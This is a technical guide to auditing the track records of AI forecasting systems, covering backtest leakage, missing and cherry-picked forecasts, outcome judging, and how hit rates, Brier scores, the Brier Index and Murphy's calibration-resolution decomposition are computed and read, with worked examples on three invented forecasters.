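*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a faint memory of an event is enough to distort a model's score. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that later happened. Its squared error would be 0.36 (0.6 times 0.6). If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

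Developers often check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried this on five leading models, using only questions settled after the cutoffs, so none of the models could have memorised an answer. Four still failed the check. Models legitimately have more information about the months around their cutoff, which affects the scores in the same way as a leak. Passing the check proves little for the same reason. Zhang and Stadie would keep backtests, but they say measuring the leak takes outside information, such as the scores of a comparable model whose training data cannot have included the outcomes.

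Some developers defend their backtests by comparing them with live results. FutureSearch says its servers block every document from after the simulated date, and its backtests rank systems in much the same order as live questions do. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports backtest scores consistent with the same systems' scores in a live weekly contest. However, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that the filter in this second backtest reads each question together with its known answer, so the outcome could affect what the filter lets through.

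Backtests seem reasonable for a developer comparing two versions of a system, since a leak may help both about equally. But a customer wants to know how accurate the system is, and a leak directly affects its measured accuracy. A good backtest is a reason to start a live trial, but it shouldn't count as a track record.

### Missing forecasts

If Forecaster C's seller removed 20 of its 24 misses, the record would show 76 successes in 80, which is the 95% that C always claimed. C would no longer look overconfident, and the auditor couldn't detect the removal from the remaining 80 rows. The auditor therefore needs a list of questions from a source other than the seller, such as a contest organiser or the customer's own log of requests.

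Open questions can distort a record even when the forecaster is honest. The question about the minister in the invented table had a deadline of 1 July. It could settle as yes on any day before then, but as no only at the deadline. An auditor who collected the record on 15 June would therefore find questions like this one settled only where the answer was yes. The auditor can avoid this distortion by counting only questions whose deadlines have passed, including those that settled early.

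If the forecaster revises its forecasts, the auditor also needs a rule for which one counts, such as the first, or the one in force a month before the deadline. Otherwise a seller can use the forecast from the final day, when the answer may be obvious.

Skipped questions are common even in well-run contests. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for bots, one bot answered 51 of the 297 questions and another answered 137. Their average scores would have put both in the top five, but Metaculus ranks bots by total points, so they finished 41st and 21st. With so few answers, their high averages may have come from skill or from luck.

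ForecastBench instead requires forecasts on 95% of the questions and enters 50% for any that are missing, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*. An entry of 50% always scores 0.25. If a forecaster averages 0.10 on the questions it answers and skips 5% of them, its overall score becomes 0.1075, which is a mild penalty. If it skipped a quarter of the questions, its score would be 0.1375, and the 50% entries would account for almost half of that. The 95% rule keeps these entries from affecting the score much. Even so, a forecaster loses nothing by skipping a question on which it would have said 50%, and it gains by skipping one that it would have got badly wrong.

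scoringutils' *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to a software package for scoring forecasts, lists other ways to fill a gap: the worst score that any rival got on that question, the rivals' average, or the score of a simple baseline. All of these are guesses about a forecast that doesn't exist. For an auditor with two forecasters to compare, it is simpler to use only the questions that both answered. That comparison is fair as far as it goes, but it says nothing about the questions one of them avoided, so the auditor should still ask why they are missing. A system that covers only economics has a good reason to skip football.

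### The best of many

Suppose that 100 systems with no skill each answer ten even-odds questions by tossing a coin. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers, 11 contain nine or ten right answers, so each system has about a 1.07% chance of doing that well. Each has a 98.93% chance of falling short, so the chance that all 100 fall short is 0.9893 to the power of 100, or about 34%. This leaves about a 66% chance that at least one system gets nine or more right, in which case its seller could truthfully advertise it as at least 90% accurate.

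Testing a system on new questions reveals this kind of luck. On ten more questions, the lucky system would again have only a 1.07% chance of getting nine or more right. Metaculus likewise picks the ten best bots using questions that only bots answered, then compares them with professional forecasters on a separate set of 99 questions. A seller who has tried many versions can do the same by reporting only the results since choosing the final one.

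An outsider can't always tell how many systems a company tried. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts anonymous entries on ForecastBench, so a company could enter several systems and later put its name on only the best one. The number matters because the more systems there are, the more likely it is that one does well by luck. Dominus tested whether any of 527 entries had beaten the market prices they were shown. An entry with no advantage would pass the test about one time in 40. Ninety entries were close enough to the market that they might have had no advantage, so about two of them should have passed by luck, and two did. Other people had already singled out those two, which makes them more interesting than entries found only by searching for winners.

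Real forecasts, unlike the coin-tossers' guesses, often depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a contest about American politics in 2025 whose entrants answer before the 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster allows for either party winning. Another assumes one winner and bases every other forecast on that, which gives it about an even chance of an excellent or a terrible score. If many systems enter, the top scorer will probably be one that assumed a winner and guessed right. An auditor can guard against this by asking for results from separate periods that did not depend on the same event.

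To judge reports of trading profits, readers also need to know how many people tried. Besides the founder who reported making $2 million, Astral Codex Ten describes another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. The post's author believes both.

An auditor can estimate how likely each gain would be by luck alone. Someone who makes fair bets breaks even on average, so the chance of multiplying the stake 57,000 times (from $35 to $2 million) is at most 1 in 57,000. If the figure is accurate and nobody added money along the way, luck is a poor explanation unless tens of thousands of people were trying. The 25% gain is much weaker evidence, because a trader with no skill who makes fair bets can have up to an 80% chance of achieving it (1 divided by 1.25) by accepting a 20% chance of losing everything. According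 to the post, the 25% gain could be luck, but the company had also beaten two prediction markets by similar margins.

Even a genuine profit doesn't measure what most customers need. A trader chooses which markets to enter, and the post attributes part of the profits to speed, since an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for small pricing errors that people wouldn't have time to find. Skill at finding those errors is of little use to a customer with a fixed list of questions. The founder with the $2 million also said he couldn't repeat it, because his system had already taken most of the easy money. Paleka and colleagues do recommend live trading as a final test, but with detailed results by topic and time span. The auditor should ask for the full history of every account, including deposits and losses, rather than accept a screenshot of one balance.

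### Who wrote the questions and judged the outcomes

A seller who writes the questions can fill a record with easy ones. ForecastBench avoids this by taking half of its questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets and generating the other half from public data with fixed templates. But questions the seller didn't write can be easy too. One template question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. Easy questions do no harm in a contest where everyone gets the same ones, but they make a score hard to interpret by itself. Reading 20 randomly chosen questions will give the auditor a fair idea of how many had obvious answers.

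Rules for judging outcomes also vary. According to Rethink Priorities, Metaculus's staff and moderators settle questions using written criteria, while PredictionBook, an older site for hobbyists, let anybody judge a question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) treats outcomes on Polymarket, a large prediction market, as reliable because money depends on them, which forces precise wording, but Paleka and colleagues point to repeated mistakes and disputes there. They also cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool judged the outcomes.

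Errors at that rate can change a ranking. If a forecaster gives 97% to an event that happens and the judge wrongly records a no, the squared difference between forecast and outcome rises from 0.0009 to 0.94. In a record of 100 questions, that one error worsens the Brier score by about 0.009. Two such errors would almost equal the gap of 0.020 between superforecasters and the best AI model on ForecastBench in October 2025.

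An auditor can check how the outcomes were judged by hiding the outcome column for 20 random rows and settling those questions again from their wording and public sources. If an AI judged the outcomes, it should be a different model from the one that made the forecasts. El Lahib and colleagues, who used one model for both jobs, acknowledge that the model could misread a page the same way both times.

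### Whether the record fits the reader's questions

A genuine, complete record may still cover the wrong subjects. Paleka and colleagues found that 3,220 of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions they examined came from a single database of armed conflicts. A forecaster that does well on those may not do well on company mergers. In the Polymarket study, Li and colleagues found that scores varied several times more between subjects than between versions of Claude. Geopolitics was the best subject for Claude Opus 4.1, with a Brier score of 0.102, and the worst for the later Opus 4.6, with 0.229. The exact figures mean little, because there were only 34 geopolitical questions and the models could not search the web. The results are still a good reason to ask for the current version's record on one's own subject.

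Time span matters too, though the best evidence comes from human forecasters. Rethink Priorities analysed more than 47,000 forecasts on PredictionBook and found that those looking more than five years ahead had a better Brier score (0.140) than those looking less than a year ahead (0.162), probably because people asked easier questions about distant events. On Metaculus, the crowd's score got slightly worse as the time span grew, from 0.151 to 0.169. On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and this error grew with the time span.

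AI forecasters are too new to have a comparable record. All the questions in Metaculus's spring tournament settled within about five months. In the Astral Codex Ten post, two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. The author, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question lay outside what these systems are probably good at, and admitted that this conclusion was convenient. Nobody yet has the results to show whether he was right. A customer with long-range questions can at least ask for forecasts of earlier milestones, though success on those is only indirect evidence.

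Conditional questions, like the one about an opposition win and a stock market crash, need their own record. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed to misunderstand what they were being asked. The institute is working on a new test. A record on conditional questions also grows slowly, because a forecast counts only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, only about ten of 50 forecasts will be scored.

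Many customers want to know about causes, which is harder still. A weak economy might make both a crash and an opposition win more likely, even if the win doesn't cause the crash, and no outcome can show what would have happened under the other party. Researchers at the institute are trying to address this with Freeciv, a strategy game that they can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. It is not yet clear how well results from a game apply to real policy.

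An overall score can hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 even-odds questions mixed with 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on all the other questions scores 0.125. One that gives 5% to every rare event but is moderately good on the even-odds questions scores about 0.10, and looks better. A customer worried about bank failures would choose the wrong forecaster from the overall score, and should ask for a separate score on rare events.

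When a record contains few suitable questions, the customer can start a new record by giving the system about 30 questions from ordinary work, with deadlines in the next few months, and saving every answer with its date. This won't produce many rare events or completed conditions, but it tests the current version on the right subjects, and the seller can't choose the questions.

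## Reading hit rates, Brier scores and the Brier Index

Sellers of forecasts usually advertise one number, but they don't all use the same measure. In 2025, CoinDesk ran the headline *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* about the prediction market. The AI forecasting company Lightning Rod advertises a Brier score of 0.1633 for its Foresight V4 model. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, reports that the best AI models score 67.9% on the Brier Index, the scale that ForecastBench now uses. Readers can't compare these figures directly, and even the two percentages measure different things. But an auditor who has the complete record in a spreadsheet can compute all three measures in a few minutes.

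### Hit rates

The hit rate is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. Forecasters B and C were on the right side for the same 76 questions, so both have a hit rate of 76%. Moving a forecast from 70% to 95% never turns a hit into a miss or a miss into a hit, which is why the hit rate can't expose C's overconfidence. (A forecast of exactly 50% is on neither side. Counting it as half a hit is a reasonable rule, as long as the auditor applies it to everyone.)

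Forecaster A gave 40% every time, which counts as answering no to all 100 questions, and it was right on about 60 of them. A forecaster with no idea which of these events are more likely can therefore get a 60% hit rate by always answering no. That rate is higher when the events are rarer. If a website lists ten candidates for one job as ten separate questions, and one of them gets the job, anyone who answers no to all ten will be right nine times.

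According to CoinDesk, Polymarket was 90% accurate a month before the outcome and 94% accurate four hours before. Readers can't tell whether 90% is impressive unless they know how often answering no to every question would have been right. The analyst excluded extreme probabilities, which probably removed some of the easiest questions. But CoinDesk also reports that outcomes are more balanced in sports markets, so the other markets presumably include many long shots, where no is usually the right answer.

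### The Brier score

Unlike the hit rate, the Brier score takes account of the size of each miss:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A 70% forecast has a squared error of 0.09 if the event happens (0.3 times 0.3) and 0.49 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In a spreadsheet with probabilities in column E and outcomes in column F, =(E2-F2)^2 gives the squared error for row 2.

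Here is the calculation for B and C:

| Questions | B's squares | C's squares |
|---|---|---|
| 12 less likely events that happened | 12 × 0.64 = 7.68 | 12 × 0.9025 = 10.83 |
| 48 less likely events that didn't | 48 × 0.04 = 1.92 | 48 × 0.0025 = 0.12 |
| 28 more likely events that happened | 28 × 0.09 = 2.52 | 28 × 0.0025 = 0.07 |
| 12 more likely events that didn't | 12 × 0.49 = 5.88 | 12 × 0.9025 = 10.83 |
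| Total | 18.00 | 21.85 |
| Brier score (total divided by 100) | 0.180 | 0.2185 |

A's score is 0.240, from 40 squares of 0.36 and 60 of 0.16. So B is the most accurate of the three by this measure, and C comes second. Nearly all of C's total comes from its 24 misses, since its 76 successes add only 0.19 between them. C still beats A because it can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but its exaggeration has cost it almost two thirds of the advantage that B gets from the same two groups. (Statisticians can split the Brier score into parts that measure these two things separately.)

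Some publications print Brier scores that are twice as large because they use Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that this formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a yes-or-no question counts once for yes and once for no. On that scale, B would score 0.36 and the worst possible score would be 2. Readers can tell which scale a publication uses by working out the score it would give a forecaster that always says 50%, which is 0.25 on the smaller scale and 0.5 on the original one. Halving the scores on the original scale makes the two sets comparable.

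### Why the gaps are squared

It would be simpler to average the plain distance between each forecast and its outcome. The trouble is that plain distance rewards false certainty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and is considering what to report. If the belief is right, each possible report has these average results:

| Probability reported | Average squared gap | Average plain distance |
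|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.2725 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.30 |

If the forecaster honestly reports 70%, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.09 the seven times in ten that the event happens and 0.49 the three times it doesn't. The average is 0.210, and no other report gives a lower one. If the gap isn't squared, each step towards 100% lowers the average, so the forecaster scores best by claiming to be certain.

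The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that an error in the forecast worsens the expected score by the square of the error. An error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 on average, and an error of 25 points adds 0.0625, which is the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

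On the invented record, plain distance wrongly ranks C ahead of B, because C's forecasts are 0.266 from the outcomes on average and B's are 0.36. A forecaster that used the same two groups but forecast 0% and 100% would do better still, at 0.24, even though its Brier score, also 0.24, would be no better than A's. This matters even if the AI isn't trying to improve its score, because a developer who chose between versions by plain distance would sell C.

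The Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates alike, which may not suit every client. Hoessly discusses an example in which an event has a 10% chance, one model gives it 0% and another gives it 25%. The first model has the better expected Brier score, 0.1 against 0.1125, because its forecast is closer to the true probability. If the event is a bank failure, most clients would prefer the second model.

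The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes false certainty more heavily than the Brier score. The University of Virginia Library defines it as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.357 if the event happens and 1.204 if it doesn't. A 0% forecast gets an infinite score if the event happens. Averaged over the 100 questions, B scores 0.545, A scores 0.673 and C scores 0.758. Both rules rank B first, but the logarithmic score's heavier penalty for exaggeration drops C to last place, behind even someone who always says 50% (0.693).

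### What counts as a good score

Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) quotes a rule of thumb that a Brier score below 0.125 is good and one below 0.1 is great. By that standard B is mediocre, although its probabilities were exactly right in both groups. The rule is unreliable because some events are harder to predict than others. The same passage gives examples: betting odds on sport tend to score between 0.18 and 0.22, while the best forecasts of rain 12 hours ahead might score between 0.05 and 0.12. Bookmakers aren't necessarily worse forecasters than meteorologists, since matches may just be harder to predict than rain a few hours away.

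Even a forecaster that knows the true chance of every event can't expect a Brier score of zero. If the chance is p, its expected score is p times (1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even-odds event and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance. Hoessly demonstrated this by estimating people's risks of smoking and osteoporosis from health survey data, treating those risks as the truth, and generating outcomes from them at random. Perfect predictions of smoking risk typically scored 0.168. Predictions of osteoporosis risk that were 10 percentage points too high scored better, at 0.064, because only 7% of the people had the condition and most outcomes were easy to predict.

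So Lightning Rod's score of 0.1633 doesn't show that its model is better than B or worse than a weather service, because scores can be compared fairly only on the same questions. A very low score can also be a warning sign. Hoessly says a score of zero may indicate an error, since a forecaster can get it only by saying 0% or 100% every time and never being wrong. If a backtest on difficult political questions comes close to zero, leaked answers are a more likely explanation than exceptional skill.

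A Brier score is even harder to interpret when the record is short. The University of Virginia Library's worked example has ten stock forecasts with a Brier score of 0.218, almost the same as C's. A computer had picked both the forecasts and the outcomes at random. Random probabilities get an average Brier score of 0.33 in the long run, so these ten forecasts were lucky.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute adopted a new scale for ForecastBench because readers couldn't make sense of Brier scores. At the time, the superforecasters had a score of 0.086 and the best AI models had 0.103. Kučinskas and colleagues, who work on the benchmark, point out that these are squared probabilities, so it's hard to say whether 0.086 is good or whether a gap of 0.017 is large. Their solution is to take the square root, which undoes the squaring, and then to turn the scale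 round so that higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On the Brier Index, a forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100%, one who always says 50% scores 50%, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 0%. B's Brier score is 0.180, which has a square root of 0.424, and subtracting that from 1 gives an index of 57.6%. A's index is 51.0% and C's is 53.3%, while the superforecasters scored 70.6%.

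B's hit rate was 76%, but its index was 57.6%. Kučinskas and colleagues warn against reading the index as the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Their example is a forecaster that gives a probability of 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't. Its hit rate is 100%, but its index is 51%, about the same as that of A, which had a hit rate of 60%.

B's forecasts are 36 points from the outcome on average, not 42.4. The square root of its Brier score is higher than that average because squaring gives large misses more weight. B's index of 57.6% means that it has the same score as an imaginary forecaster that says 57.6% for every event that happens and 42.4% for every event that doesn't. Few customers are likely to find this intuitive, but the 50% mark is useful.

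A forecaster that knows nothing and says 50% every time will have a Brier Index of 50%, which Epoch AI, a research group that also publishes ForecastBench results, describes as corresponding to "an uninformed guess". An equally uninformed forecaster that picks probabilities at random will average about 42%. If only 10% of the events in a record happened, a forecaster that said 10% every time would have an index of 70%, close to the superforecasters' figure, without identifying which events were more likely. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty before converting them to the index, but a seller that computes its own index may not.

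The institute's announcement said that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, questioned this, and the institute published a correction on 5 March. With only one question, the square root cancels the square and leaves the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecaster gets the highest expected index by reporting 0% or 100% rather than its actual estimate. This incentive weakens as the number of questions grows. In the institute's example, where every event has a 70% chance, the best report is already very close to 70% with ten independent questions.

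The order of the steps makes a large difference. ForecastBench averages the squared gaps over the questions and then takes the square root, so its rankings did not change. Someone who converts each question separately and then averages the results is back to averaging plain distances. On the invented record, this mistake would give B 64.0% and C 73.4%, making C look like the better product. An auditor who receives an index from a seller should recompute it from the individual forecasts.

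### One gap on two scales

The Brier score and the Brier Index always rank forecasters in the same order, but the same gap in Brier score can correspond to different gaps in the index. Improving a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the index by 2.3 points, while improving it from 0.05 to 0.03 raises the index by 5.0 points.

This affected the Forecasting Research Institute's own projections. A straight line through the Brier scores of the best AI models reached the superforecasters' level in March 2027, while a straight line through the same results on the Brier Index reached it in May 2027. The dates differ because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other, and Kučinskas and colleagues say they have no strong evidence about which scale shows the straighter trend. In July 2026, the institute reported that AI had probably reached parity already, many months before either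 projected date but within the wide margins of error around both.

Sellers can also choose the description that suits them. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters scored 80.3 on the Brier Index and the best AI scored 75.8, on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It converted these figures to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI's error rate was about 50% larger. The arithmetic is correct, but the AI's error is 23% larger if measured by the square root of the Brier score, as in the index (24.2 points from perfect instead of 19.7). Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, and an AI company would probably have described the same results as a gap of 4.5 points.

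Changes in scores over time need the same caution, because a score can change when the forecasts haven't. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on these questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in 2024. The index fell because of the way ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. ForecastBench's downloadable results also switched from Brier scores, where lower is better, to the index, where higher is better, on 4 March 2026. The column names stayed the same, so anyone who charts the whole file will see a jump at that date that comes from the change of scale.

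### The score a forecaster should expect

An auditor can learn more from a Brier score by comparing it with the score the forecaster's own probabilities imply. Metaculus' *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes assuming that each event really has the probability p the forecaster gave it. The expected squared gap for each forecast is then p(1 − p), and the average of these values over the record is the Brier score the forecaster should expect. In the spreadsheet, this takes one more column, with the formula =E2*(1-E2), which doesn't use the outcomes.

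For B, p(1 − p) is 0.16 on each of the 60 less likely events and 0.21 on each of the other 40. The average is 0.180, which is exactly B's score. For C, p(1 − p) is 0.0475 on every question, so its forecasts implied an expected score of 0.0475. Its actual score was 0.2185, more than four times as high.

The same comparison with stated confidence makes the hit rate more useful. C was 95% sure of every answer, so it should have been right about 95 times in 100, but it was right 76 times. B was 80% sure on 60 questions and 70% sure on 40, so its expected number of hits was 76, which matches the number it got.

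According to Metaculus, an actual score much worse than the expected one means that the forecaster was overconfident or was often on the wrong side of 50%. An actual score much better than expected suggests that the forecaster leaned the right way but was underconfident. In simulations of 1,000 questions each, overconfidence mostly improved the expected score, while random errors in the probabilities mostly worsened the actual one. Both make the actual score worse than expected, so the gap alone doesn't identify the cause.

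Small gaps may be luck. If B's probabilities were exactly right and it answered another 100 questions of the same kind, its score could easily differ from 0.180 by 0.02. C's gap of 0.171 is far too large to be luck.

Passing the check is much less informative than failing it. A forecaster that always says 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and an actual score of 0.25, so it passes perfectly, and A passes too. Nobody should therefore rank forecasters by how small the gap between the two scores is. A seller who knew a client did this could move every forecast to 50%.

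Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a fourth forecaster added 10 points to each of B's probabilities, giving 30% to the less likely events and 80% to the more likely ones. Its forecasts would be too high on every question, but its expected and actual scores would be identical. A simple measure that Hoessly describes, calibration in the large, would reveal this bias. It is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened.

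| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Actual Brier score | Average forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.240 | 0.240 | 40% | 40% |
| B | 0.180 | 0.180 | 40% | 40% |
| C | 0.0475 | 0.2185 | 41% | 40% |
| B plus 10 points | 0.190 | 0.190 | 50% | 40% |

The average forecast shows that the fourth forecaster expects too many events to happen. It would not reveal C's errors, which almost cancel out because C's forecasts are too low in one group and too high in the other. Both comparisons take seconds once the spreadsheet exists, so it makes sense to run both.

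## Separating calibration from resolution

C's Brier score is worse than B's, and much worse than C's own probabilities implied. A forecaster can score poorly because its probabilities don't match how often the events happen, or because it fails to separate likely events from unlikely ones. A client can often correct the first fault but not the second, so neither comparison is enough to decide what to do about C.

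In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that measure these faults separately:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error raises the score (lower is better) when the stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. Resolution lowers the score to the extent that the forecasts separate likelier events from less likely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

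### Three parts from three scores

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter derivation than Murphy's and needs only Brier scores. The auditor scores three sets of forecasts on the same questions. The first set contains the forecaster's original forecasts. The second replaces each forecast with the share of events in its group that happened, which corrects the calibration after the fact. The third uses the base rate for every question.

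The invented record already contains all three sets for C. Its actual forecasts score 0.2185. Correcting them means replacing 5% with 20% and 95% with 70%, which produces exactly B's forecasts, and those score 0.180. Giving the base rate every time is what A did, and A scored 0.240. The three parts are differences between these scores:

- Calibration error is C's score minus the corrected score: 0.2185 − 0.180 = 0.0385.
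- Resolution is the base-rate score minus the corrected score: 0.240 − 0.180 = 0.060.
- Uncertainty is the base-rate score itself: 0.240.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| B | 0 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.180 |
| C | 0.0385 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.2185 |

In the spreadsheet, the formula =AVERAGEIF(E:E,E2,F:F) gives the corrected forecast for row 2 by averaging the outcomes of every row with the same probability. The auditor can then compute the Brier score of the corrected column.

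### Where the formulas come from

Consider one group of questions to which the forecaster gave the same probability, p, and suppose that a share q of the events happened. The squared gap is (1 − p)² for the events that happened and p² for the rest, so the group's average is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the next step, which is to add and subtract q². The average then becomes:

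(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for saying p when q was right. The second is the score the group would have received if the forecaster had said q. In C's 95% group, the first term is 0.0625 (0.25 squared) and the second is 0.21 (0.7 times 0.3), for a total of 0.2725. In the 5% group, the terms are 0.0225 and 0.16. Averaged over all 100 questions, the first term is 0.0385, which is C's calibration error, and the second is 0.180.

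The last step splits this 0.180. If the auditor ignores the groups, the outcomes vary around the base rate by 0.240 on average (0.4 times 0.6). Events happened 20% of the time in one group and 70% in the other, and this difference accounts for 0.060 of the variation, which is the resolution. The remaining 0.180 is variation within the groups, which the forecaster didn't predict.

| Part | Formula | Better when | Other names |
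|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Average of (stated probability − observed frequency)² | Lower | Reliability, miscalibration |
| Resolution | Average of (observed frequency − base rate)² | Higher | Discrimination |
| Uncertainty | Base rate × (1 − base rate) | Neither | |

Both averages count each group in proportion to its number of questions. The name "reliability" is confusing because a higher value means a less reliable forecaster. AI researchers often report expected calibration error instead, which averages the gaps without squaring them. C's is 0.19, because its forecasts were 15 points off on 60 questions and 25 points off on 40. An auditor therefore can't compare one seller's expected calibration error with another's "reliability".

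Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when half of the events happen, and it is zero when all or none do. Zhu and Ebert, two weather forecasting specialists, stress that it doesn't depend on the quality of the forecasts. It can still determine which of two forecasters gets the better Brier score. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two doctors who estimate the chance of a disease in different patients. The first has a Brier score of 0.13 and the second has 0.23. But 10% of the first doctor's patients and 45% of the second's had the disease, so the uncertainties were 0.09 and about 0.25. The first doctor did worse than someone who gave every patient a 10% chance, while the second did slightly better than someone who gave every patient a 45% chance.

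Resolution measures whether a forecaster's numbers separate more likely events from less likely ones, even if the numbers are wrong as probabilities. Yates gives the example of a stock analyst who assigns 0%, 20%, 40% and so on to days when the market rises, and 10%, 30%, 50% and so on to days when it doesn't. These numbers are absurd as probabilities, but the resolution is perfect because no number covers both kinds of day. Similarly, if B had swapped its two probabilities, giving 70% to the less likely events and 20% to the more likely ones, its resolution would still be 0.060, but its calibration error would rise from zero to 0.25.

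### Correcting an overconfident forecaster

A has no calibration error, but it can't help a client decide which of two events to prepare for. Real forecasts can have much the same weakness. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) examined a panel of professional economists' average forecasts of the chance that the American economy would shrink in a given quarter. Over 195 quarters, the forecasts were reasonably well calibrated however far ahead the economists looked, but those made a year ahead barely distinguished the quarters in which the economy shrank from the rest.

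Yates suggests that the label "no skill" fits any forecaster who, like A, gives the same probability every time. He adds that choosing the right probability still takes knowledge, and that an experienced banker could do this for loan defaults far better than most people. A client who didn't know how often such events happen would learn something from A's first forecast of 40%, but nothing more from the other 99.

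C sorts events as well as B does, but its probabilities are too extreme. Its client can correct them by reading 95% as 70% and 5% as 20%. Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle, but it can't improve resolution. No such correction could turn A's forecasts into B's, because A's forecasts don't indicate which events are more likely.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, compared four sets of next-day rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. A world-leading European system scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the base rate every day. However, its resolution was 0.044, higher than that of two of its three rivals. Its calibration error was 0.066, and removing all of it would have improved the score to 0.200, better than any rival's actual score.

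Perfect correction is hard to achieve. One of those rivals, a version of the same forecasts that meteorologists had corrected statistically, scored 0.232. They used a different correction method, so this isn't an exact test of the 0.200 figure, but the higher score is unsurprising. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, splitting the score of a past record overstates what correction would achieve.

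The reason is that the auditor takes the corrections from the same outcomes used to score them. In an extreme case, if C had given 100 slightly different probabilities, such as 5.01% and 5.02%, each forecast would be a group of one. The "corrected" probability would be 0% or 100%, depending on what happened, and the corrected score would be a perfect zero. The split would give C the highest possible resolution, 0.240, although its ability to forecast hadn't changed.

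A client can guard against this by working out the correction from older forecasts and testing it on newer ones. The correction is worth using if it improves the scores of the newer forecasts. It should stay in a written table, because people who merely know that an AI is overconfident tend to discount its good advice as well. C's table would have only two rows, and neither would cover an 85% forecast if C ever gave one. The client could estimate a value between the two rows, but that would be a guess until some 85% forecasts had settled. The client would also need a new table for each new version of the system.

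### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram is a chart of stated probability against observed frequency. Drawing one takes the same grouping as the split. For each group, the auditor finds the average stated probability, the share of events that happened and the number of questions:

| Forecaster | Stated (across) | Observed (up) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 100 |
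| B | 20% | 20% | 60 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 40 |
| C | 5% | 20% | 60 |
| C | 95% | 70% | 40 |

The auditor plots each row as one point on a scatter chart, then draws a diagonal from corner to corner, where the stated probability equals the observed frequency, and a horizontal line at the base rate. In the sketch below, dots mark the diagonal and dashes mark the base rate of 40%.

```
100% |                                        .
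 90% |                                    .
 80% |                                .
 70% |                            B         C
 60% |                        .
 50% |                    .
 40% |----------------A------------------------
 30% |            .
 20% |  C     B
 10% |    .
  0% |.
     +-----------------------------------------
      0%      20%     40%     60%     80%     100%
```

A's only point and B's points all lie on the diagonal. A's point is also on the base-rate line, while B's are well away from it. C's points are at the same heights as B's but closer to the left and right edges of the plot.

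Siegert notes that calibration error and resolution both appear on this chart as distances. A point's vertical distance from the diagonal is the group's calibration gap, and its vertical distance from the base-rate line is how far the group's event rate was from the average. C's right-hand point is 25 percentage points below the diagonal and 30 above the base-rate line. Its left-hand point is 15 above the diagonal and 20 below the base-rate line. Squaring these distances and averaging them over the 100 questions gives a calibration error of 0.0385 and a resolution of 0.060.

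Correcting a forecaster moves its points sideways until they reach the diagonal. Their heights stay the same, so the resolution does too.

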